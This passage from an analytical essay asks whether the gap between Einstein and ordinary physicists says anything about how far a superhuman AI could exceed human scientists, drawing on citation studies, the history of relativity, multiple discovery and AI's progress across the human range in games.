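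Much of Merton's evidence came from people who had benefited. Nobel laureates told the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman in the 1960s that the best-known author of a paper gets most of the credit. Merton also quotes the biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby, who wrote two papers together, published them back to back, and took turns as first author. The paper with Lewontin's name first received 525 citations, and the other received 310. Lewontin was better known among the population geneticists who read the papers. Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's gave the results, which may have interested more people, but the two men thought the difference in citations was largely due to Lewontin's name.

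Misplaced credit alone would make the gap in recorded output larger than the gap in real contributions. What Merton called *cumulative advantage* also widens the gap in real contributions. A scientist with slightly better training or a slightly better position gets more recognition, which brings money, colleagues and equipment, and these help to produce the next result. Ability therefore accounts for only part of the gap in contributions.

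*Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) cites a study by Bol and colleagues in which applicants who narrowly won a grant later accumulated more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly lost. Reviewers had judged the two groups to be almost equal, so the difference is hard to attribute to ability. The difference in funding does not measure how much more the winners discovered.

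Losing a single race to publish seems to matter less than scientists fear. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used a database of protein structures to find teams working on the same structure at the same time. The teams that lost the race got 21 percent fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal. In an earlier version of the paper, Hill and Stein (2023) conclude that these races are not winner-take-all, and that losing made a team only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. These differences are small, so priority can explain a hundredfold gap only if many such advantages build on one another.

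To the extent that Merton is right, the distance between Einstein's record and an ordinary physicist's overstates what extra ability does. A machine above the human range might then be first to most of the discoveries it pursued, but these would mostly be discoveries that science would have made later anyway. No one could project its lead forward from the way gaps grow in human careers, either. Merton points out that inequality would grow without limit if the rich only got richer, but that other forces dampen it, and he warns that "the extrapolation of local exponentials is notoriously misleading".

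Output is similarly unequal in many disciplines, as we would expect on Merton's explanation, since every discipline gives its members credit. If the cause were instead that discovery rises steeply with ability, it might seem a strange coincidence that the steep part always falls near the top of the human range. But the difficulty model can explain this well, because open problems always lie just beyond the ability of the people who have tried them, which keeps the steep part near the level of the field's best researchers.

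### Luck and a lasting personal factor

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to separate luck from a scientist's lasting traits. They analysed the careers of 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and measured each paper's impact by its citations in the ten years after publication.

Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won the Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn for work he did late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists publish their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their career, but this reflects how many papers they write at each stage. When the researchers shuffled the citations among each person's papers, the timing of the most-cited one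 looked the same.

If luck decides *when* the best paper comes, it might also decide how good it is. Sinatra and colleagues tested a model in which all scientists draw their papers from the same pool and differ only in how many they write. It failed, because the people with the most successful single papers also tended to do well with their others. They therefore proposed the formula

citations = *Q* × *p*.

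Here *p* is the potential of a project, which depends on luck and has the same distribution for every scientist. *Q* is a property of the scientist and stays roughly constant throughout a career. A paper does extremely well when a scientist with a high *Q* happens to pick a project with a high *p*. Ranking physicists by *Q* identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations or number of papers.

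Luck varies far more than *Q*. The variances that Sinatra and colleagues report imply that a scientist one standard deviation above the mean in *Q* gets about 1.6 times the typical number of citations for every paper, while a paper one standard deviation above the mean in luck gets about 2.6 times. But *Q* affects every paper a scientist writes, so it matters a great deal over a career. A scientist with a *Q* of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations. A scientist with a *Q* of 10 who writes 100 papers can expect the most cited one to get 250.

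The formula allows a rough comparison between a better machine and a faster one. Doubling the number of papers adds only seven citations to the best paper of the scientist with the low *Q*. If luck kept the same distribution, writing a million papers instead of 100 would raise the citations of the best one only about tenfold. So the 10,000-fold advantage in speed that Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement gives a machine would raise its best paper's citations about as much as a tenfold increase in *Q*. This calculation extrapolates from human careers to far more papers than anyone has written, and it doesn't show how to build a machine with a higher *Q*.

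*Q* may not measure ability, because Sinatra and colleagues calculated it from citations and none of the physicists took a test. They acknowledge that *Q* might reflect a person's education or institution, in which case the mathematics would be the same. In *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020), Simkin argues that any ability behind a high *Q* is more likely to be a talent for marketing. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021), he offers an explanation that doesn't involve talent. Studies of how misprints spread suggest that scientists copy about 80 percent of their citations from other papers' reference lists, so a paper that already has citations easily picks up more. The simplest model of such copying does not match the physicists' careers, but Simkin shows that a modified version could.

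*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) reports that the formula also fits careers in film, music and books. But *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu and colleagues, 2017) finds that it explains differences between people, not how one person's success rises and falls, since a person's best works tend to come close together.

Ibrahim and Zaki's study of software developers is the most direct test of how much of a person's success is lasting. They measured a work's impact by how many other software packages came to depend on it, then compared the impacts of works *k* places apart in the same developer's career. A permanent advantage should make even distant works similar in impact, while momentum, where one success temporarily lifts the next, should fade as *k* grows. They fitted the formula *A* + *Bρ*ᵏ to this similarity, where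 *A* is the permanent part and *Bρ*ᵏ shrinks with distance. In their main analysis, the permanent part accounted for only about a fifth of the persistence, and the rest behaved like momentum. Even the permanent part may not be ability, because other developers' judgments of someone's code also depend on that person's visible identity and country.

Software may differ from physics in this respect. But if *Q* is partly momentum, reputation or position, a machine cannot raise its *Q* just by thinking better. The formula sets no upper limit on *Q*, and a system with a *Q* of 1,000 would write papers a hundred times as successful as those of a scientist with a *Q* of 10. But the data come from the careers of 2,887 physicists, so they cannot show whether such a system is possible.

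### One model on two scales

The small-gap and large-gap versions of the argument can be the same model with ability measured on different scales. The small-gap version implies that output rises very steeply with ability, while the large-gap version implies that output rises in proportion to it.

Suppose an ordinary physicist is at 0 on some scale of ability, Einstein is at 7, and each step doubles output. If the ordinary physicist produces 1 unit, Einstein produces 128. On a second scale, a person's position equals their output, so the ordinary physicist is at 1, Einstein is at 128, and output is proportional to ability. Both scales describe the same two people with the same output, so no study of their careers could show which scale is right.

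Using the distance between two people to place a machine on a scale causes problems, as the table shows for an AI "as far above Einstein as Einstein was above an ordinary physicist".

| | Position on the first scale | Its output | Position on the second scale | Its output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary physicist | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Einstein | 7 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| AI the same distance above him | 14 | 16,384 | 255 | 255 |

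The same description can fit a machine with twice Einstein's output and one with 128 times his output. Aaronson's von Neumann standard for superintelligence is ambiguous in the same way unless someone specifies the scale.

The two scales agree when used consistently. A machine at 8 on the first scale is at 256 on the second, and it produces 256 units either way. But we cannot tell from the human data whether any machine is at 8. For that, we would need to know how far a given improvement in hardware or training moves a system along the scale. Bostrom's prediction that AI would pass Witten moments after passing the village idiot is therefore mainly a claim about how fast engineering will progress. It could be true, but the similarity of two human brains is only weak evidence for it.

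### Two curves that agree about people

Even if everyone agreed on a scale and on where the machine stood, they would still have to choose a curve relating ability to output. For example, 2ˣ doubles at every step, while 100/(1 + 99·2⁻ˣ) almost doubles at each early step and then levels off towards 100.

| *x* | 2ˣ | 100/(1 + 99·2⁻ˣ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 8 | 256 | 72 |
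| 12 | 4,096 | 98 |

Suppose all humans lie between 0 and 4 on the ability scale. Within that range, the two curves differ by at most about 13 percent. Luck alone commonly changes the citations of a physicist's paper by a factor of 2.6, and very few people are near the top of the range, so it would be hard to tell the curves apart even with a large study. At 8, one curve gives more than three times as much output as the other, and at 12 it gives about 42 times as much. The human data could therefore reasonably be read as fitting either curve, but the two curves lead to very different conclusions about a far more capable AI.

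Similarly, Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, fitted Shockley's data with a model that has a maximum, unlike a log-normal distribution. Zener assumed that output is the product of *n* independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum. The average of each factor is then half its maximum, so the average product is (1/2)ⁿ of the largest possible product. With three factors, nobody can produce more than eight times the average.

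At Los Alamos, 161 researchers published 258 papers in four years, an average of 1.6 each, from which Zener's model gives a maximum of about 13 per researcher. His curve closely matched the observed one, and three factors were enough to fit all of Shockley's examples of publication rates. The curve also reproduced the places where Shockley's data departed from a log-normal distribution. Zener was pleased that the number of factors was three, since he had told students for years that research requires curiosity, the ability to learn, and intellectual vigour.

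The fit does not show what causes his maximum, and the cause is not obvious. A machine might publish well over 13 papers if researchers stop there because their brains get tired, but if they stop because each paper needs months of measurements, the machine would have to wait for those too.

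## What Einstein's discoveries owed to his ability

Career statistics cannot show how a particular discovery came about. Einstein's notebooks, letters and drafts are better evidence, and historians have used them to follow parts of his work almost page by page. They include no ability test, so any IQ quoted for him is a guess. The best substitute is to compare him with his rivals and see how close other very able people came to the same discoveries and what held them back.

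### Special relativity

Physicists in 1900 thought of light as a wave in an invisible medium, the ether, much as sound is a wave in air. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism gave light a single speed, about 300,000 kilometres a second, which physicists took to be its speed relative to the ether. The Earth's motion through the ether should then have made light seem slightly faster in some directions than in others. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this difference in 1887 and found no difference of the expected size.

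George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently suggested that motion through the ether shortens objects by just enough to hide the effect. Lorentz also introduced a quantity he called local time. For something moving at speed *v*, the local time at a distance *x* along the direction of motion is approximately

*t*′ = *t* − *vx*/*c*²,

where *t* is ordinary time and *c* is the speed of light. In a train 300 metres long that travels at 30 metres a second, the local times at the two ends differ by a tenth of a trillionth of a second. Lorentz regarded local time as an aid to calculation and *t* as the true time. By 1904 he had essentially the exact equations, which physicists still use and call the Lorentz transformations.

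The French mathematician Henri Poincaré went further. In 1900 he explained local time as the time moving observers would read if they set their clocks by exchanging light signals. In 1904 he stated a principle of relativity, that the laws of physics are the same for an observer at rest and one in steady motion. In June 1905 he corrected Lorentz's equations and worked out their mathematical structure. Einstein's paper reached its journal at the end of that month.

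Einstein arrived at the same transformations from two assumptions, the principle of relativity and a speed of light that is the same for every observer. Together they imply that whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on who is observing. If a lamp flashes in the middle of a moving railway carriage, a passenger sees the light reach both ends at once. Someone on the platform sees the rear wall move towards the light and the front wall move away from it, so the light reaches the rear first. Neither is mistaken, because light has the same speed for both of them.

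Lorentz and Poincaré kept the ether and the distinction between true and apparent time. Einstein called the ether superfluous and treated every observer's time as equally real. Special relativity is therefore a breakthrough as this report defines the term, even though no experiment could have distinguished his equations from theirs.

Ability is a poor explanation for why Einstein succeeded where Lorentz and Poincaré did not. Lorentz already had a Nobel Prize, and Poincaré was among the best mathematicians alive. Lorentz later wrote that he had failed mainly because he clung to the idea of one true time, which suggests commitment to an old idea rather than a lack of reasoning power. Age is not a well-supported explanation either, although both men were 51 and Einstein was 26. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, note that studies have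 found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept such changes in scientific thinking.

Einstein thought special relativity had been ripe for discovery by 1905. He also said the French physicist Paul Langevin would have found it if nobody else had.

### From falling bodies to curved space

Special relativity left out gravity. In Newton's theory the Sun's pull acts instantly across space, but in special relativity observers in relative motion disagree about which events happen at the same instant.

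In 1907, while working at the patent office in Bern, Einstein realised that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight. Someone in a closed lift likewise cannot tell whether it is standing on the Earth or accelerating upwards through empty space. This idea, the equivalence principle, rests on the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate, which physicists had known since Galileo. Some of its consequences follow without any new measurement. For example, light crossing an accelerating lift follows a curved path relative to the lift, so gravity must bend light as well.

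Einstein went further by thinking about a spinning disc. If someone on the disc measures it with a short rod, the rod contracts when laid along the rim, because it is moving lengthwise, so more rod lengths fit around the edge than on a disc at rest. The rod doesn't contract when laid along a diameter. The measured circumference is therefore more than π times the diameter, which is impossible in the flat geometry taught at school. Since acceleration and gravity are equivalent, Einstein concluded that flat geometry might fail near heavy bodies too. The historian John Stachel has called the disc the "missing link" in the story of general relativity.

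Einstein did not know the mathematics of curved spaces when he moved to Zurich in the summer of 1912. Marcel Grossmann, a friend from his student days, was a professor of geometry there. Grossmann found the mathematics Einstein needed in the work of Bernhard Riemann, who had begun the subject in 1854, and of Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita, who had published a full account in 1901. Newton's theory describes gravity with one number at each point, but the new theory required ten. Together these make up the *metric*, which gives the separation between neighbouring points in space and time. Einstein and Grossmann still had to find the field equations, which describe how matter and energy determine those ten numbers.

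Einstein's equations for gravity had to agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak and conserve energy and momentum. He also wanted them to hold however anyone labels the points of space and time, a property called general covariance. He tried one candidate after another in a notebook during the winter of 1912 to 1913. According to *Genesis of general relativity* (2012), he considered equations very close to the final ones about three years before he published the final ones in November 1915, and one page of the notebook contains an approximate form of them.

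Then he gave them up, apparently because he thought they did not reduce to Newton's theory in the way his earlier work on unchanging gravitational fields had led him to expect. *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023) points out that the notebook contains equations without explanations or derivations, so historians partly have to guess at his reasons. Straumann (2011) concludes in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* that Einstein missed the final theory by "a hair's breadth" and that his difficulties delayed it by about three years.

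In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a theory of gravity that historians call *Entwurf* ("outline"), after its German title. In Straumann's judgment, it had almost every essential element of general relativity. But its field equations were wrong, and they held only in certain coordinate systems. Einstein then devised an argument that no acceptable equations could hold in every coordinate system, and he defended the theory for more than two years.

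### Mercury and November 1915

Astronomers already had a measurement that could have exposed the mistake. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns. The pull of the other planets explains most of the turning but leaves about 43 arcseconds a century unexplained, an amount that takes more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree. Urbain Le Verrier, one of the astronomers who had predicted Neptune, reported the discrepancy in 1859. He again proposed unseen matter, perhaps a planet, as the cause, but this time nobody found it.

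In 1913, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso used the *Entwurf* theory to calculate the advance of Mercury's perihelion and got only 18 arcseconds per century. Einstein kept the theory and did not publish the figure.

He abandoned it only in October 1915, the date that Weinstein (2012) gives. By then he had also discovered that the theory did not treat rotation as he wanted, and that his argument for its equations was flawed. On four successive Thursdays in November he submitted papers to the Prussian Academy. The first went back to the equations of the notebook. The third derived Mercury's 43 arcseconds, and the fourth gave the final field equations. In modern notation they are

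*R*μν = κ(*T*μν − ½*g*μν*T*).

Here *g*μν is the metric, *R*μν describes the curvature that follows from it, *T*μν describes matter and energy, and κ is a constant. *T* without subscripts is a single number, the sum of certain parts of *T*μν. Einstein added the term containing it only on 25 November. Without that term, the equations conserve energy only if matter has a special property, which he had simply assumed two weeks earlier. Weinstein argues that the new term grew out of Einstein's own paper of 4 November. The space around the Sun is empty, so the right-hand side is zero there with or without the term, which is why Einstein could calculate Mercury's orbit correctly a week before he had the final equations.

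Historians disagree about how Einstein returned to the equations he had discarded. He later credited mathematics, and John Norton's reconstruction broadly supports him. Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn argue that he was guided by physics. On their account, he changed the quantity that represented the gravitational field in the *Entwurf* theory and found that this led him back to those equations.

Either way, the theory took from 1912 to 1915 mostly because Einstein still had thinking to do. He acquired no new measurement in those years that the theory depended on, and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit had been known for more than fifty years. A faster or more careful thinker could have saved much of that time. This is good evidence for step 5 of the argument, that thinking can sometimes produce a breakthrough without new data, but it is far from enough to support Yudkowsky's claims about how little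 evidence Einstein needed.

### Hilbert and the page proofs

Einstein visited David Hilbert, the most celebrated mathematician in Germany, in Göttingen in the summer of 1915. Hilbert then tried to combine Einstein's approach to gravity with the physicist Gustav Mie's theory of matter. He presented his paper on 20 November, five days before Einstein presented the final equations, and the printed version contains essentially the same equations.

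Hilbert's published paper is dated 20 November 1915, five days before Einstein's paper of 25 November, so for a long time many physicists and historians believed that Hilbert found the field equations of general relativity first. Renn and Stachel (2007) reject the view that he had found an independent "royal road" to the theory. With Leo Corry, they had studied page proofs of Hilbert's paper that the printer stamped on 6 December 1915. In these proofs Hilbert's theory is not generally covariant, because he adds four equations that hold only in special coordinate systems. The surviving pages also lack the explicit field equations. By the time the paper came out on 31 March 1916, Hilbert had removed the four equations, written out the field equations and cited Einstein's paper, but the date at the top had not changed.

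The physicist Friedwart Winterberg objected in *On The Hilbert-Einstein Priority Dispute* that a third of a sheet is missing from the proofs, so they prove nothing about priority. His objection holds for the field equations, which could have been on the missing piece. But the four extra equations are on the surviving pages, so Hilbert's theory still differed from Einstein's in early December. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science stressed in its reply to Winterberg that Hilbert changed the text in early 1916 without changing the date.

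*The Relativity of Discovery* agrees that, given the proofs, Einstein could not have taken his last step from Hilbert, but it leaves open how much Hilbert was reacting to Einstein. Hilbert's proofs do contain a more compact formula from which the gravitational part of the correct equations can be calculated, so he was very close to those equations, whichever man wrote them down first.

Hilbert came that close within about five months, but he was a much stronger mathematician than Einstein, and he started from Einstein's metric and Einstein's idea that it represents gravity. Einstein wrote to him on 18 November that covariant equations were easy to find and that the hard part had been recognising that they generalise Newton's law. Hilbert's work is therefore strong evidence that somebody else would soon have taken the last step, but hardly any evidence that somebody else would soon have taken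 the first ones, which Einstein had taken between 1907 and 1912.

### Would someone else have found them?

Sociologists have long argued that discoveries depend less on individuals than people tend to think. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. They include the calculus of Newton and Leibniz and the theory of natural selection, which Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* also gives as examples. Also on the list are sunspots, which four people discovered in 1611, and the conservation of energy, which five people arrived at in the 1840s. The list includes the length contraction that Lorentz and FitzGerald proposed, but neither theory of relativity is among its physics entries.

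Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, puts the number of multiple discoveries, those made independently by more than one scientist, in the thousands. He writes that they suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough scientists attend to the problem. In 1961 he had made a stronger claim, proposing that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that only one person seems to have made (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

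A list of multiples cannot establish that, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. Ogburn thought a list of those would mean little, since nobody has a reason to invent something again once it is widely known. He was right, but the same reasoning makes Merton's claim very hard to refute. If two people make a discovery, that supports the claim, and if only one does, Merton can say that others would have made it too if the first person hadn't published.

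Discoveries that other scientists overlooked are a fairer test. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and hardly anyone noticed. In 1900, three botanists reported similar results within months of one another. Scientists did rediscover the laws, as Merton would predict, but it took 34 years, so even an "inevitable" discovery can be delayed by a generation.

Merton argued in 1961 that a scientific genius makes many discoveries that others would have made separately, and so does the work of a whole group of less able people. Einstein's work in 1905 fits this fairly well. He published a theory of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, and the Polish physicist Marian Smoluchowski published his own the following year. Special relativity, also published in 1905, fits too, since Lorentz and Poincaré had the equations and lacked only the interpretation.

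It is harder to judge how much general relativity owed to Einstein's ability. Mie, Max Abraham and Gunnar Nordström also published theories of gravity between 1912 and 1914. Nordström's was the most serious competitor. It described gravity with a single number at each point, agreed with special relativity, and had all bodies fall at the same rate. But it predicted that gravity does not bend light, and that Mercury's orbit should turn about 7 arcseconds a century in the wrong direction. Without Einstein, physicists might have accepted a theory like this for some time and explained the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit by unseen matter.

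Physicists later found another route to Einstein's equations, after they had learned to describe forces as exchanges of particles. By the 1960s several of them, including Feynman, had argued that a consistent theory of a force carried by a massless particle with twice the spin of a particle of light leads to general relativity. They all knew which equations they were hoping to reach, so it is hard to say how soon anyone would have found them without that knowledge. A clean test would be to give someone the physics of 1907 and nothing later. That is impossible with people, but researchers have begun to try versions of it with AI.

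Historians differ over how much depended on Einstein. Renn emphasises how far Einstein reorganised knowledge that classical physics already contained, which suggests that without him the discoveries would have been delayed rather than missed permanently. Einstein may have thought otherwise. His collaborator Leopold Infeld recalled him agreeing that others would soon have found the special theory of relativity, but doubting that the same was true of the general theory. Ten to fifty years seems a defensible estimate of the delay.

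### When eminent scientists die

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) measured what happens when a field loses a leading scientist. It studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. Sudden deaths make a good test because they are unlikely to be related to how the field was going. The study followed 5,267 pairs of a star and a coauthor, and compared the coauthors with similar scientists whose own star collaborators had lived. After the death, the coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The fall was steeper for coauthors who worked on closely related topics, but no steeper for those whose star had good connections to funders, so the coauthors seem to have lost the star's ideas rather than the star's influence.

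The 2019 study by Azoulay and colleagues followed fields instead of coauthors. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which 452 star scientists had been active before they died with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive. After a star's death, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, while the number by other scientists rose by 8.6 percent. Total output rose by about 5 percent, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The number of papers by other scientists that ended up among the most-cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, and the growth came from papers that cited nothing from the existing subfield.

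Outsiders, some of them with good ideas, had apparently been reluctant to challenge an eminent scientist. If so, part of such a scientist's output replaces work that others would have done, and the scientist's publication record overstates what the field would lose without that person.

That finding applies only loosely to Einstein. The 452 came from a pool of about 5 percent of the profession, and they died at an average age of 61, when most of them had presumably done their best-known work. Einstein would have reached that age around 1940, but the question is what would have happened if he had died in 1906. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. For example, the life sciences seldom have the very small teams of pure mathematics.

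### Thirty years on a unified theory

Einstein can also be compared with himself later in life. From about 1925 until his death in 1955, he worked mainly on a unified field theory, which he hoped would derive gravity and electromagnetism from a single geometry and also explain particles. He tried a fifth dimension, a new way of comparing directions at distant points, and a metric of sixteen numbers instead of ten. None of these theories produced a prediction that experiments confirmed. He still did important work on other subjects, including a 1935 paper with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen on what physicists now call entanglement, but nothing on the scale of general relativity.

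Einstein's ability may have declined somewhat. He was 46 in 1925, and average scores on tests of fast reasoning fall from early adulthood onwards. But he was already 36 when he finished general relativity, and a gradual decline doesn't obviously explain why he made no comparable discovery in the thirty years after 1925. Sinatra and colleagues found that, in the careers they studied, a physicist's most-cited paper was as likely to be among their last as among their first.

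Bad luck could plausibly explain why none of Einstein's three best papers came after 1925. If half of his papers came after that year and his three best were equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence, all three would land in the first half about one time in eight.

Missing data probably mattered more. Einstein was trying to unify gravity and electromagnetism, two of the four basic forces that physicists now recognise. The other two act inside atomic nuclei, and physicists worked them out between the 1930s and the 1970s with the help of particle accelerators that did not exist in 1925. The unification that succeeded in the 1960s joined electromagnetism to one of these nuclear forces and left out gravity.

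Einstein also chose his problem and his method. He declined to build on quantum mechanics, which he considered incomplete, while younger physicists used it to explain atoms, chemical bonds and the behaviour of metals. He had also come to believe that he could find the right laws by looking for the simplest mathematics, and he cited general relativity as proof. If Janssen and Renn are right that he arrived at that theory in 1915 through physical reasoning, he spent thirty years relying on a method that had not produced it.

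Einstein's choice of problem and his lack of data are hard to separate, because a problem is a bad choice when the data needed to solve it are missing. Together they seem to explain more of his failure to find a unified theory than his age does. Nobody else has produced a confirmed theory that unites gravity with the other forces either, although thousands of physicists have tried with much better data than he had.

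Einstein was lucky to be born when he was. If he had been born in 1829, he would have turned 26 before Maxwell published his equations, while Riemann's geometry was still an unpublished lecture. If he had been born in 1929, he would have turned 26 in 1955, when both relativity theories were already in textbooks and the unified theory was still out of reach. Paul Dirac, who was 23 when quantum mechanics began in 1925, later said that in those years a second-rate physicist could easily do first-rate work.

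For step 2 of the argument, this means that high ability was not enough even for Einstein. He needed a great deal of it, and few people could have worked on the field equations for more than three years and found the mistakes in their own published theory. But Poincaré and Hilbert had at least as much mathematical ability, and in 1935 Einstein still had most of the ability he had in 1915.

### Which kind of "new"

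Einstein's work only made special relativity arrive earlier than it otherwise would have. Other people already had its equations, and Einstein himself thought somebody would soon have supplied the interpretation.

General relativity also came earlier because of Einstein, possibly by decades. Most individual physicists of the time might never have reached it on their own, just as Einstein would never have reached the Standard Model on his own. Physicists as a whole are much less likely to have missed it, because particle physics later provided another route to the theory, but nobody can test this.

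Other scientists could understand general relativity when Einstein published it. Karl Schwarzschild, an astronomer serving in the German army on the Russian front, read Einstein's November papers and sent him an exact solution for the gravity around a star before the end of 1915. Judging by this precedent, an AI that surpassed today's physicists by as much as Einstein surpassed his contemporaries would give them theories some decades early, and the best of them could begin to use those theories within weeks.

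## Whether the pattern among humans continues above the human range

An AI could surpass today's physicists as Einstein surpassed his contemporaries only if ability can exceed the best human's (step 3) and one scale fits both people and machines (step 4). Nobody has observed a mind above the human range doing physics, so the evidence on step 3 comes from games that computers have mastered, theories about why people differ, and comparisons with other animals.

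### How wide the human range is

If all humans are close together in intelligence, as the small-gap version holds, we might expect an improving AI to go quickly from the level of the weakest people to that of the strongest. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked at how long this took on tasks with good records and found that it took decades in games.

Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as many points as their opponent. Human ratings run from around 800 for a beginner to the record of 2,882. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to get from the bottom of that range past the top. AI took about 38 years to cross the human range in draughts (checkers), according to *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*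 (AI Impacts, 2020), and more than 30 years in Go, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Katja Grace, AI Impacts, 2020). AI Impacts (2020) also reports that AI took about 20 years to get from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft. On ImageNet, a test of naming what is in a photograph, it took only 3 years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

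Progress in computer Go looks sudden or gradual depending on where one starts counting. Programs had passed human beginners by 1987, but in September 2015 none had beaten a professional in an even game. By March 2016 AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. The *Superintelligence FAQ* used those six months as evidence that the range of human ability is narrow, but they cover only the last part of the rise from beginner to champion.

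AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concludes that the human range is large compared with the space below it. It also cites the Putnam competition, an undergraduate mathematics contest in which a third of one year's entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

One reason to be careful with this conclusion is that the number of years depends on how quickly computers improved. Early chess programs worked through possible sequences of moves, and looking one move further ahead multiplied the work many times. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) reports that a chess program gains only 30 to 60 Elo points each time its hardware doubles. At 60 points per doubling, getting from 1,300 to 2,800 takes 25 doublings, or about 50 years if hardware doubles every two years. Programs of that kind would therefore have needed decades even if the human players' brains were very similar.

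Second, much of the range comes from practice. A brilliant physicist who learned the rules of chess this morning also starts near the bottom. A reader of Grace's post compares the difference between a beginner and a champion to the difference between a general language model and the same model after extra training on one subject. General models might need twenty years of progress to match the gain from that training, but we would learn little from this about how far apart people are in general ability.

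Other measures make the range look narrower. The psychologist David Wechsler compared human capacities in 1935 and found that, on those with a natural unit, such as running speed, the best person in a thousand is often only two or three times as good as the worst. An experiment from the 1960s measured how quickly different animals learn to pick the odd object out of a set. Measuring learning speed partly removes the effect of practice. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The children were nearly as far from the best humans as from the monkeys, though some of that gap is presumably due to age.

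### Similar brains and a wide range

Scott Alexander, the blogger and psychiatrist who had written the *Superintelligence FAQ*, changed his mind about Go because of Grace's data. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), he tried to reconcile the records from games with the similarity of human brains.

One of Alexander's explanations is that brains did not evolve for tasks like chess. The brain solves hard problems of motion when a person catches a ball, yet most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only the game Minecraft. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, but it does only a couple of operations a second however fast the computer is. Weak chess players may be using their brains in a similarly roundabout way, while strong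 players have found a more direct one. People could then differ greatly in chess ability despite having nearly equal underlying capacity.

Alexander admits that driving is a problem for this explanation. Driving relies on seeing and moving, which brains did evolve for, but in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

He thought the best explanation for the data was that humans are so far above other animals that even small differences among humans are large by comparison. On an imaginary "Zoological IQ" scale, he gave a mouse 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Most of the distance from mouse to Einstein is then within the human range, so an AI that improved at a steady rate would spend most of its time there.

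Alexander looked for a real measure to replace the imaginary one. The encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size, is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzees to humans seems larger than the step from mice to chimpanzees if we subtract the quotients (5 units against 2) but smaller if we divide them (three times against five), so the quotient doesn't settle how the three species are spaced.

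If the human range really is that wide, the good news for Alexander is that AI would take a long time to cross it in fields such as scientific planning, as it did in chess. The bad news is that evolution got from an ape to a human quickly, so intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design works, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge. He ended the essay unsure whether either was true.

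### Differences that come from defects

Katja Grace has a different explanation, which would make the width of the human range almost irrelevant to AI. Most mutations that affect a complicated organ make it worse. Each generation adds new ones and natural selection removes them only gradually, so everyone carries some. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in ability, then the most able people have the same brain design as everyone else, but with fewer faults.

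In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) compares the variation in human intelligence to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. Some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slowest does two miles an hour because it has a broken fuel tank, which somebody could mend in an afternoon. A hobbyist's home-built car that reaches the same speed still lacks two centuries of engineering, so the hobbyist would be wrong to expect it to do hundreds soon.

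An AI at the level of an ordinary person may be like the hobbyist's car. Einstein's brain was almost the same as an ordinary person's, but that doesn't show that a machine as capable as an ordinary person is almost as capable as Einstein. Grace's argument is a strong objection to the small-gap version because that version relies on this inference.

The mutation explanation also limits the large-gap version of the argument. Suppose ability depends only on the number of harmful mutations that affect it, and that an average person has 100 and Einstein had 60. Someone with none would be further above Einstein than he was above the average. But any gain beyond that would need a better design, and we couldn't learn from differences among people how hard that design is to find or how much it would add.

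Repairs could still raise intelligence a lot before they run out. Alexander cites a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering, taken to its limit, could produce people a hundred standard deviations above average in intelligence. The calculation has to assume that the effects of genes keep adding up far beyond the range in which anyone has measured them.

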